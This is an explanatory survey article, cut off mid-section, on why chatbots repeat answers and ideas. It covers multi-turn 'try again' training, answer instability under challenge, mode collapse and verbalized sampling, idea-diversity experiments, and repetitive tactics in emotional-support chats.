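People who run an open model on their own computer control the software that turns scores into tokens, so they have more freedom to change its settings. Someone using an ordinary chat app usually has to accept its maker's settings and can change only the wording of the request. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra may use recurring phrases across sessions. Developers might once have tried a penalty for this, but OpenAI offers them a written instruction that lists words and phrases to avoid. Unlike a penalty, an instruction can ask for a new idea as well as new words, but the model may not follow it.

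## The same wrong answer after "try again"

In the earlier bedtime example, the chatbot said 11:30 instead of 10:30 and repeated the mistake when told to try again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this happens with mathematics problems. They trained the small open model Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning. In this form of post-training, the model attempts many problems, a program rewards correct final answers, and training makes similar answers more likely. The model had one attempt at each problem, so it never practised responding to a failure.

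Liu and colleagues then gave the trained model up to five turns per question, telling it after each failure only that its answer was wrong and to try again. When it failed all five turns, it gave the same answer every time in about 70% of cases. This figure excludes questions the model solved, so it does not measure how often answers were repeated across all conversations.

One of their puzzles assigns numbers to the letters of the alphabet in a repeating pattern and asks for a missing value, X. The trained model answered 2 five times, and its working was identical from the second turn to the fifth. Before the training, the model had answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1. The correct value is 1, so its fourth answer was right, but the checking program rejected it, perhaps because the model had written "X = 1" instead of "1". The model then changed its answer to −1.

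### Fewer distinct answers

Liu and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, and compared each with the same model before that training. They measured the share of answers that the model had not already given to the same question.

| Model size (parameters) | Training method | New answers before | New answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
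| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The four methods are variants of reinforcement learning that differ in how they use rewards to change the model. The share fell least with PPO, by 5.9 percentage points. It fell by 9.7 points for the smallest model and 12.3 for the largest, but the smallest model had started much lower and lost more than a quarter of its original share. The table can't be used to rank the methods, because each was applied to a different model.

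Such training is partly meant to narrow a model's answers, since a model that has learned the right answer should give it nearly every time. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, single-attempt training raised the share of problems that the 3-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts from 52.3% to 79.7%. Narrowing does harm on the remaining problems, where the model has settled on a wrong answer.

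### Collision probability

Liu and colleagues explain the repetition with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, then

$$\mathrm{Coll}(q)=\sum_y q(y)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H(q)}, \qquad H(q)=-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$$

H is the entropy, which is low when a few answers have most of the probability. The inequality holds because the collision probability is the average of q(y) over answers drawn from the model, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is −H.

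Suppose a model gives 11:30 a probability of 0.8, and 10:30 and 9:30 a probability of 0.1 each. The collision probability is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34.

| Probabilities | Collision probability | Lower bound, exp(−H) | Chance of five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 33% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.5% |

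Even with the narrower distribution, all five answers are identical only a third of the time. For that to happen 70% of the time, one answer would need a probability of about 0.93 on every attempt.

The calculation assumes that the model draws each answer from the same distribution, as if it had not read the earlier turns. Liu and colleagues state this assumption and justify it on the grounds that single-attempt training does not guarantee any skill in conversation. But a chat model does read the earlier turns, and they can make a given answer more or less likely.

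### What changes when the model reads its earlier answer

Reading the history could help a great deal. Suppose 10:30 is the right answer and has a probability of 0.1 on the first attempt. A model that ignores the history has a 19% chance of finding it within two attempts and a 41% chance within five. A model that excludes each rejected answer has a 51% chance within two attempts and, with only three candidates, is certain to find it by the third attempt.

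Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible model that reads the history does at least as well as the best one that doesn't, because it could always ignore the history. The proof doesn't cover a model that uses the history badly. For example, self-reinforcement may make a model more likely to repeat an old answer that is still in the context.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing its first answer affects how often a model changes it. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave them advice supposedly from another model, and asked for a final choice. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer and in 13.1% when they showed it. When the advice contained no information,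 the model never changed an answer it could see.

Simple copying does not fully explain this. Kumaran and colleagues gave the model an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted answers and 8.8% of its own, so it must have been using the question as well as the earlier answer.

Copying was a larger factor in the very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) that Gumaan (2026) examined in *Feedback That Backfires*. In one test of software tool calls, Gumaan added a faulty call and the resulting error message to the context. The probability of the faulty call, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so the main cause was probably the text of the call itself. An instruction not to repeat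 the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats even more common, because it restored the original input, and greedy decoding gives the same output for the same input.

Gumaan chose the faulty calls in advance, and the models initially gave them low probability, whereas Liu and colleagues' model repeated its own answers. This difference may matter because *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) reports that recording a failed move pulls its probability towards a level that no longer depends on how likely the move was before. A record could therefore make an unlikely move more probable and a favoured one less so. Preference tuning, which trains a model on comparisons between replies, removed most of the effect, so the results from very small models may not carry over to a finished chat assistant.

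### Training with "try again"

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on repeated attempts at the same question. They call the method unary feedback as observation, or UFO, because the model observes only one kind of feedback. It uses an ordinary collection of questions with known answers, so it needs no new data. The model answers a question and a program checks the result. If the answer is wrong, the software adds a message such as "try again" to the context, which still contains all the failed attempts, and the model answers again. The exchange ends when the model answers correctly or runs out of turns.

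The reward then depends on the whole exchange:

$$R=\gamma^{t}-\lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

The first term rewards a right answer in turn t and is zero if the model never finds one. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so a right answer in the third turn earns a quarter as much as one in the first. This discourages the model from guessing carelessly and relying on later attempts. The second term penalizes repetition, where T is the number of turns, E the number of different answers and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.8λ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones.

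Any new answer avoids the penalty, so a chatbot that moved from 11:30 to noon would do as well on it as one that moved to 10:30. Only the first term favours the correct time, and that term doesn't take the working into account. In one transcript, the trained model earned a reward for correctly finding the unknown in a matrix problem, although it had miscalculated the inverse.

Training over five turns raised the success rate by up to 14% compared with single-attempt training. The comparison was fairly strict because the single-attempt model could draw five independent answers, so its earlier mistakes were not part of its input. Five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters gained between 5.5 and 10.9 percentage points on the type of mathematics problem used in training.

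Most results on other subjects also improved. After training on mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.2% on a general knowledge test with the new method and 66.8% with single-attempt training. However, a Llama model of similar size fell from 44.5% to 39.8% on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages.

Several comparisons show what the parts of the method contributed:

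- **More turns:** Training with up to ten turns brought no significant gain over five.
- **The message:** An explicit "try again" raised peak success by more than 8% compared with a blank prompt. The paper reports some benefit even when the message appears only during training, but the project's web page, *UFO*, reports none.
- **The shrinking reward:** It cut the number of attempts by about 10% and left the success rate about the same.
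- **The repetition penalty:** The share of non-repeated answers rose from 79.7% to 92.8% over the course of training. This compares early training with late training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with small models. Their method also needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as a bedtime calculation. That excludes requests for a different way to fall asleep and requests for product ideas, a task where researchers have also seen answers become less varied.

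### Larger models and more informative feedback

Larger models also get stuck. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models such as Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to ten attempts at each question. On multiple-choice tests, the models often stayed with one or two options over several rounds of feedback, even though eliminating the rejected options would soon have left only the right one. Most of these tests used temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's answers, so any change of answer came almost entirely from the history in its input.

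More informative feedback helped considerably. In one condition, the models read only "The answer is wrong!" In another, GPT-4.1 mini, which knew the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing it. With the explanations, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems from a mathematics contest, 26.7 percentage points more than with the bare message. The models still fell short of the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated was possible if the models used all the feedback.

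Raising the temperature with each attempt made answers more varied but hardly more accurate. It worked better to generate 25 answers at a time, discard those that had already failed and pick one of the rest. This prevents the model from repeating rejected answers, which it often does otherwise.

Jiang and colleagues found that in multiplication problems, models that were more confident in their first response were no less likely to end up with the right answer. This fits poorly with the idea that narrow probabilities cause the repetition. However, they measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a response, which can be low when a model is unsure of its wording, even if it nearly always reaches the same result.

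The problem seems to persist in newer models but varies widely. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on seven benchmarks and found that some resubmitted a failed attempt unchanged, while others made good use of detailed feedback. On a set of specialist reasoning tasks, five independent attempts solved at most about 14%, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts when another model criticised each failure. A model's success without feedback is a poor guide to how well it will revise. On a programming benchmark, the gap between the best and worst model was 10.8 percentage points with independent attempts and 51.7 points when the models saw details of the failed tests.

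*Query Your Way Out* (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must identify a hidden target over several turns. It found that three large open reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, often fixed on a few candidates at the start and then used the feedback poorly.

Other researchers have changed how models are trained. *MulFeRL* (2026) replaces the bare "try again" with comments that identify errors and suggest how to fix them. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which the user adds or corrects information. It uses problems that a model could usually solve when it received everything in one message. When the model failed to solve them over several turns, GPT-4o traced more than 70% of the errors to the model's own earlier replies. The paper's training method rewards a final reply for resembling the one the model would have written with all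 the information at once. This could help a user who corrects a detail, but a user who writes only "try again" gives the model no new information.

### Dropping a right answer

In Liu and colleagues' training, "try again" follows only wrong answers. A model trained this way could learn that a challenge always means its answer was wrong. But users also question right answers, and a chatbot that has correctly said 10:30 should not switch to 11:30 just because someone asks "Are you sure?"

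In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeatedly challenged models' answers, whether or not the answers were right. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1% after up to nine requests to "think again". Repeating the question without a challenge changed accuracy by no more than 2.8 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% over five turns that combined "You are wrong" with a rewording of the question. GPT-4o was steadier on a different test, falling from 89.5% to 84.1%.

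Some models mainly have one of the two faults. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, asked five models about 2,500 solvable word problems and then challenged each answer in three ways, including "Are you sure?" The table gives the range across the three challenges for four of the models.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
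|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70-billion Llama version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong answers, which is the problem Liu and colleagues set out to fix. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also dropped many right answers. Since 95% of its first answers had been right, it lost far more right answers than it gained. The correction rates for the other models are based on few cases. Claude, for example, got only about 50 of these problems wrong at first.

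A short calculation shows when changing answers pays off. Suppose a challenge makes a model correct a share r of its wrong answers and drop a share d of its right ones. If a is its accuracy before the challenge, its accuracy changes by

$$r(1-a)-d\,a$$

This is positive only if a is below r/(r + d), the level at which accuracy settles after many challenges in He and colleagues' model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a chemistry model, when told it was wrong whether or not it was, dropped 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge would raise accuracy only if fewer than about one in five answers had been right before it. Low starting accuracy may therefore explain why GPT-4.1-nano, which started at about 10% on a very hard test, improved by about 2 percentage points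 under repeated challenges.

Both faults can occur in the same model. In Kumaran and colleagues' latitude experiment, Gemma was more likely to keep its first answer when that answer was visible, but it also overreacted to disagreement. When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice reduced Gemma's confidence about two and a half times as much as the advice's stated reliability justified.

Rewarding a model like GPT-4o just for changing its answer would push it towards the behaviour of the DeepSeek model. Training could guard against this by sometimes challenging a right answer and rewarding the model for keeping it. The model would then have to check its answer before deciding whether to change it, because a challenge would no longer always mean the answer was wrong.

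## Ten product ideas requested one at a time

Many replies can satisfy a user who asks for another idea, as long as they are good and not already on the list. The user usually has nothing to correct. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked GPT-4o for one new fitness product idea, in exactly one sentence, and repeated the request until they had ten. Each request included the model's earlier ideas, as it would in a chat app. They ran 99 of these sessions at temperature 1.

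For comparison, 99 people also entered ten ideas one at a time and could look back at their earlier ones. Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people but excluded 22 who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, where they might have searched the web or asked a chatbot.

### Counting new categories

Embeddings, which are used to compare texts by meaning, were misleading here. A model's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both products had sensors, tracking and an app. Two people's recommendations to eat fruit every day had a similarity of only 0.37, because they worded the advice differently.

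Deng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o label every idea with one of nine fitness goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, for 28 possible categories in all. In the paper's example, the first idea is labeled "Cardio & Endurance", "Progress & Mastery" and "Subscription / Coaching". The second is labeled "Strength & Muscle", "Progress & Mastery" and "Smart Equipment". Because "Progress & Mastery" repeats, the second idea adds only two new categories, bringing the total to five.

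To measure how quickly this total grew, they fitted a straight line to each session. If C_n is the number of different categories in the first n ideas, the standard formula for the slope of that line is

$$b=\frac{1}{82.5}\sum_{n=1}^{10}(n-5.5)\,C_n$$

The slope is roughly the number of new categories each further idea adds. It can be at most 3.0, because each idea has only three labels.

This measure tracks kinds of ideas, so it reflects recycled suggestions only indirectly. Portable dumbbells and portable kettlebells would probably get the same three labels, so the second idea would add no new category even though it is a different product. Turning a smart jump rope into a jump-rope app would add a category, although a user might see it as a repeat. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When Deng and colleagues repeated the sorting with a Gemini model, its labels matched GPT-4o's 76.9%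 of the time.

### Slopes for people and models

For both GPT-4o (average slope 1.023) and people (1.020), each idea after the first added about one new category and reused two old ones. GPT-4o covered fewer categories than people only when Deng and colleagues combined sessions. A hundred ideas from ten people covered 26.3 categories on average, while a hundred ideas from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 18.8.

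Deng and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. The first was a persona, an invented or real person whose perspective the model should adopt. Ordinary personas, such as a retired accountant and a college student who enjoys Zumba, came at random from a large public collection. The second was a revision prompt, in which they told the model to list ten short titles, make them bolder and more different from one another, and then expand each into a sentence. They later repeated the experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in August 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the average slopes.

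| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea at a time | 1.020 | 1.023 | 0.895 | 0.992 |
| One at a time, ordinary persona | – | 0.875 | 0.680 | 0.816 |
| Revision prompt, all ten in one reply | – | 1.354 | 1.204 | 1.410 |

Neither newer model did better than GPT-4o when giving one idea at a time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse than people. GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasoning model, but Deng and colleagues ran it at a low reasoning setting.

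Personas lowered the slope in all three models. The persona stays in the context for all ten ideas, which keeps them centred on the same interests. Some of this narrowing comes from following the prompt, which asks for ideas from one person's perspective. Deng and colleagues also tried 99 "creative" personas, mostly fitness entrepreneurs such as a co-founder of Peloton. These left GPT-4o's slope about the same but lowered the slopes of the two newer models about as much as ordinary personas did.

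The revision prompt produced the steepest slopes, but unlike the other conditions, it had the model revise its ideas and write all ten in a single reply. In an appendix, Deng and colleagues test revision separately. They took the ten ideas that GPT-4o had given one at a time and asked it to make them bolder and more different. The slope rose from 1.023 to 1.105, about a quarter of the gain from the full revision prompt. For sessions with an ordinary persona, the slope rose from 0.875 to 0.930, which could be chance.

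A user who already has ten ideas can therefore expect only a modest gain from asking the chatbot to make them more different. Asking for a list of short titles first and details later looks more promising. The appendix doesn't show whether this works because the titles are short or because the model produces all ten together. Deng and colleagues favour the first explanation, at least in part, because a short title leaves less text to influence the next idea. People who followed the same two steps did not benefit in this way.

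### Did early ideas narrow later ones?

Deng and colleagues interpret the flattening curves as fixation, a term from psychology for early ideas narrowing later ones. In their example, a model that has suggested a smart device with progress tracking might keep proposing products with sensors and feedback. This is plausible because the model generates each token based on everything before it.

But the curve would flatten even if earlier ideas had no influence at all, because the list of categories is finite. Imagine a program that picks all three labels at random, with every category equally likely and no memory of earlier picks. Its nth idea adds, on average,

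$$2\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{n-1}+\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\right)^{n-1}$$

new categories. That is 3 for the first idea, 1.9 for the fifth and 1.1 for the tenth, and the slope over ten ideas is about 1.75. This program cannot be fixated, yet its slope is far below 3.0. Real ideas are not spread evenly over the categories. If apps and wearables are much more popular than furniture, the total will grow more slowly still.

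GPT-4o found new categories about as quickly as a person, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because people may themselves be fixated and similar rates can have different causes. A person might run out of things they know about fitness, while a model might keep returning to the most common products.

In an earlier version of the paper, Deng and colleagues tested this more directly by giving each GPT-4o session a different person's first idea and asking for nine more. Leaving out the first ideas, groups of ten sessions covered 18.35 categories with the borrowed starting points and 18.34 without them. If the first idea strongly shaped the rest, the sessions with different starting points should have covered more categories. The model seems to have moved on to much the same kinds of products wherever it started.

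### Ten new chats or one long one

People often advise opening a new chat when a chatbot repeats itself. This should help if fixation is the main problem, because a new chat contains no earlier ideas. Deng and colleagues drew groups of ten sessions at random, took only the first idea from each, and counted the categories. This corresponds to opening ten new chats and requesting one idea in each, so it can test the advice.

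The slopes give an estimate of how many categories ten ideas from a single chat cover. The first idea contributes three categories, and each of the other nine adds about b more, where b is the slope, so the total is roughly 3 + 9b. For GPT-4o, that is 3 + 9 × 1.023, or 12.2. If later ideas don't add more categories on average than earlier ones, this estimate is too high by at most 0.8.

| | First ideas from ten new chats | Ten ideas from one chat (estimate) |
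|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.71 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.14 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.22 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o, a different ordinary persona in each chat | 14.05 | 10.9 |
| People (ten people, or one person) | 14.29 | 12.2 |

All three models gave a wider range of ideas when asked for ten in one chat than when asked for one in each of ten new chats. Having the earlier ideas in the chat and being asked for a new one evidently helped the model avoid repeating itself. GPT-5.6 Sol was the extreme case, as its first ideas from ten new chats covered only 4.22 categories, when ten ideas with identical labels would cover three. A user who opened a new chat for every idea would have received nearly the same kind of product each time.

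The ideas became less varied when the model could not see its earlier ones, which counts against fixation as the main explanation for limited variety in these chats. Earlier ideas may still limit variety somewhat, since the same model produced more varied ideas with the revision prompt. However, that prompt included an explicit instruction to make the ideas bold and different, while the ordinary prompt was only a request for a new idea.

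A user who opens a second chat only after collecting ten ideas in the first would probably get few new kinds of products, because GPT-4o covered about 12 categories in one session and only 18.8 in ten sessions. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories across all 99 sessions only from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 much of the text was garbled.

Adding something different to each new chat worked much better. When GPT-4o was given a different ordinary persona in each of ten chats, its first ideas covered almost as many categories as those of ten people. Combining ordinary personas with the revision prompt gave the widest range. Across 99 sessions, those ideas covered 264 of the 810 possible label combinations, compared with 208 for people and 89 for GPT-4o with neither change.

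The added text can be random instead of describing a person. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues put a random noun before each request and a random three-letter fragment at the start of each sentence in the reply. They asked GPT-5.1 a thousand times for five interesting battlefields in world history. The model named only 19 different battlefields without the random text, all in Europe or America, and 1,307 with it.

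Luo and colleagues also cite a test called NoveltyBench, in which keeping the chat history and asking for a different answer worked best of several simple methods. That agrees with the estimates from Deng and colleagues' slopes. Neither result shows what happens in much longer chats, where good ideas may run out, or when the user starts a new chat, pastes in the old list and asks the chatbot to avoid it.

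### Why first ideas resemble each other

The similar first ideas are a case of mode collapse, in which a model gives most of its probability to a few of the many acceptable answers. For example, in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model five separate times for a joke about cars, and each time the car got a flat tyre because it "ran over a fork in the road".

They trace mode collapse partly to the people whose ratings guide post-training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may prefer a conventional answer to an equally good but unusual one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. For a given prompt, they model the reward R for an answer y in this way:

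$$R(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log p_0(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here u is the answer's real usefulness and ε is noise. The probability p₀ comes from the model before post-training and measures how typical the answer is. If α is positive, raters reward text for being typical.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but their helpfulness ratings could differ. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality. But the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it.

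Post-training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best solution is

$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$$

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Its effect is like lowering the temperature to T = 1/γ. In the earlier sleep-tip example, "phone" had a probability of 0.67 at temperature 1. Typicality bias with a γ of 2 would raise that to 0.87, and the chance that five separate chats all name "phone" would rise from 13% to 49%.

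Ratings are only one cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at successive stages of post-training in Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama. The poems scored 45.4% out of a possible 100% before post-training, 20.8% after training on example conversations and 10.8% after training on preferences. The larger drop came before the preference stage, so typicality bias in preference ratings cannot explain it. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning also narrowed answers, and it used a checking program instead of human preferences.

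Later work also points to the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that, across versions of the open model Olmo 3, the same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are more varied than the human text they should match. Variety also differs between models from different companies. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) requested ten separate answers to each of many marketing briefs and found no consistent link between variety and training for reasoning.

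### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. The user asks for, say, five jokes together with the probability of each. The idea is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary requests.

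Much of the benefit may come from requesting several answers at once. In one study, human raters scored pairs of jokes from ordinary requests at 1.83 on a four-point scale of dissimilarity. Jokes from a plain list of five scored 2.93, and also asking for probabilities raised this only to 3.01. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems, where the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for a list, or worse. For example, when GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers, it covered 92.8% of the correct answers with an ordinary list prompt and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

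### From separate chats to one conversation

Typicality bias explains why separate chats start with the same joke better than it explains repetition within a chat. The formula applies to answers to the same prompt, but within a chat the prompt changes with each request because it includes the earlier jokes. The most typical reply to "tell me another one" is a different well-known joke, so a strongly collapsed model could tell a series of conventional jokes without repeating any.

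GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this distinction. Its first ideas were far more alike than GPT-4o's (4.22 categories instead of 8.71), but its slopes within a session were almost the same (0.992 and 1.023). A model can evidently become much more uniform across chats without getting much more repetitive within one, at least over ten ideas and by this coarse measure.

Post-training can still reduce variety when a model sees its earlier answers. In one condition of their poem test, Zhang and colleagues requested each new poem in the same conversation, and variety also fell as post-training progressed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that post-trained models wrote less varied stories than their original versions, even when they wrote several in a shared context and were told to make them diverse.

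Zhang and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling within conversations. One model tried to persuade another, which was playing a potential donor, to give to charity. With ordinary prompting, one simulated donor ended by thanking the persuader again and again. With verbalized sampling, the donor model proposed several replies with probabilities at each turn, and the software picked one. The donor's replies within a conversation then became more varied, close to the level of real people. Other researchers have tried the method in emotional-support chats. Choosing replies at random is riskier for an assistant, which has to stay helpful and consistent, than for a simulated donor, which can object or change its mind without doing any harm.

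## The same kind of advice in emotional-support chats

Someone who asks for another product idea wants the same kind of reply every time, but someone who describes a bad week might want advice after one message and a question or some sympathy after the next. So a chatbot that always gives advice can seem repetitive even if every suggestion is new, as with the earlier user who worried about work, shorter hours and a partner. Zhan and colleagues measured this kind of repetition in real support conversations, then trained two small models to vary their approach.

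### Ten tactics

They call the conversational moves tactics. Their list of ten comes from *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, which covers single replies. Many of the same researchers worked on that study, and they drew on psychological theories of empathy. The examples below are invented replies to a user whose employer has cut their hours.

| Tactic | What it does | Example |
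|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests a solution or a way to cope | "Ask your manager for a meeting." |
| Information | Gives a fact or points to a resource | "Some unions offer free legal help." |
| Paraphrasing | Restates what the user said or feels | "So the cut came without warning." |
| Validation | Treats the user's feelings as normal | "Anyone would be worried." |
| Questioning | Asks about the user's situation or feelings | "How did you find out?" |
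| Reappraisal | Offers another way to see the situation | "The cut wasn't your fault." |
| Empowerment | Praises or encourages the user | "You'll get through this." |
| Emotional expression | Expresses the supporter's own reaction | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
| Self-disclosure | Describes the supporter's own experience | "That happened to me too." |
| Assistance | Offers the supporter's own help | "I'm here if you want to talk." |

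A sentence can contain several tactics or none. Zhan and colleagues trained their labelling program on 3,164 sentences that an annotator with a background in psychology had labelled by hand. On new sentences, the program's average accuracy score was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. It was best at recognising questions (0.94) and worst at recognising reappraisal (0.59), which has fewer typical words.

### Stickiness over three turns

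As a formula, the stickiness of a tactic T, or its chance of reappearing in the next reply, is

$$P(T\in \text{reply}_t \mid T\in \text{reply}_{t-1})$$

Zhan and colleagues illustrate the problem on their project page with a user who is overwhelmed at work. The user first writes that the manager keeps adding projects, then that refusing might look incompetent, and finally that everything feels urgent. Each time, the chatbot restates the problem (paraphrasing) and calls the user's reaction understandable (validation). Both tactics from the first reply reappear in the second and third, which makes four repeats out of four opportunities, or a stickiness of 1.

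In a more varied version, the chatbot first validates the feeling and asks which projects are involved. Its second reply argues that setting limits is a sign of professionalism and encourages the user. Its third suggests finishing one small task that day and encourages the user again. Only the encouragement carries over from one reply to the next, so the stickiness is one in four, or 0.25.

### Older chatbots and human supporters

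Zhan and colleagues analysed 322 conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. A panel of three language models had identified these conversations in two public collections. For comparison, the study also included 50 conversations with human supporters.

Stickiness was 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Llama 2, but only 0.27 for people. The models gave advice in 64–89% of their replies and information in 63–80%. They asked questions in 25–34%, while people did so in 42%. The tactics the models used most were also the ones they repeated most. Models and people scored almost the same on a standard measure of similar meaning.

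The two sets of conversations also differ in ways unrelated to the supporter. Three of the human conversations that Zhan and colleagues have published begin with the same sentence about feeling detached, so the people seeking support were probably following prepared scenarios. The chatbots' users brought their own problems, and some may have asked for advice repeatedly. All three models are now old, and the study has no comparable figures for the leading models of 2026.

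### How much of the gap comes from longer replies

A long reply has room for more tactics, so it is more likely to repeat one from the previous reply. The human supporters wrote about 21 words and used 1.97 tactics per reply. Zhan and colleagues also had two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family respond to the same conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the models wrote 70 to 75 words and used 4.5 to 4.7 tactics per reply.

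A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a supporter chooses tactics afresh for every reply, without regard to the previous one. Let p_k be the probability that a reply contains tactic k, and let m be the average number of tactics per reply, which is the sum of the ten probabilities. Counting all tactics together, the expected stickiness is

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k^2}{\sum_k p_k}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{10}$$

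The two sides are equal when all ten tactics are equally common. By this standard, people would have a stickiness of at least 0.20 by chance alone, and the Qwen3 models at least 0.45. The older chatbots gave both advice and information in most replies, so their chance level was probably also well above the human one. Much of the gap between 0.27 and 0.50 could therefore come from how many tactics each reply contains.

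Stickiness rises further if a supporter has favourite tactics. A supporter that picks four of the ten tactics at random for each reply has an expected stickiness of 0.4, while one that always uses the same four has a stickiness of 1, even if it ignores its previous reply. Stickiness alone therefore doesn't show whether a supporter is copying its previous reply or following a fixed habit.

Zhan and colleagues also report how often a tactic appears when the previous reply did *not* contain it. If long replies or fixed habits fully explained the repetition, a tactic would be just as likely after a reply without it as after a reply with it. The two probabilities are fairly close for people but far apart for the models. Zhan's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Emotionally-Intelligent AI Systems*, which includes the study, plots them separately for each tactic, so the difference can't come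 only from mixing common tactics with rare ones.

But differences between users could produce such a difference. Suppose half the users want advice and half just want to talk. A chatbot gives advice in 90% of its replies to the first group and 10% of its replies to the second, whether or not its previous reply contained advice. Across all the conversations, advice then follows advice 82% of the time and follows a reply without advice 18% of the time. This happens because the chatbot is reasonably responding to what each user wants.

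The second probability makes it unlikely that reply length alone explains the models' stickiness, but it doesn't show that earlier replies cause the stickiness. A better test would compare replies with the same number of tactics within the same conversation.

The study of single replies compared human and model responses that were closer in length. It collected responses to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Human writers with a background in psychology averaged 234 words and 5.5 different tactics per response, while three models averaged 147 to 234 words and 5.1 to 5.5 tactics. The template described earlier, which begins with paraphrasing and validation, fitted 83 to 90% of the models' responses but 40% of the human ones. The models were more uniform than the human writers even though both used about the same number of tactics. However, the study measured similarity between responses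 to different people, not repetition within a conversation.

### A reward for changing tactics

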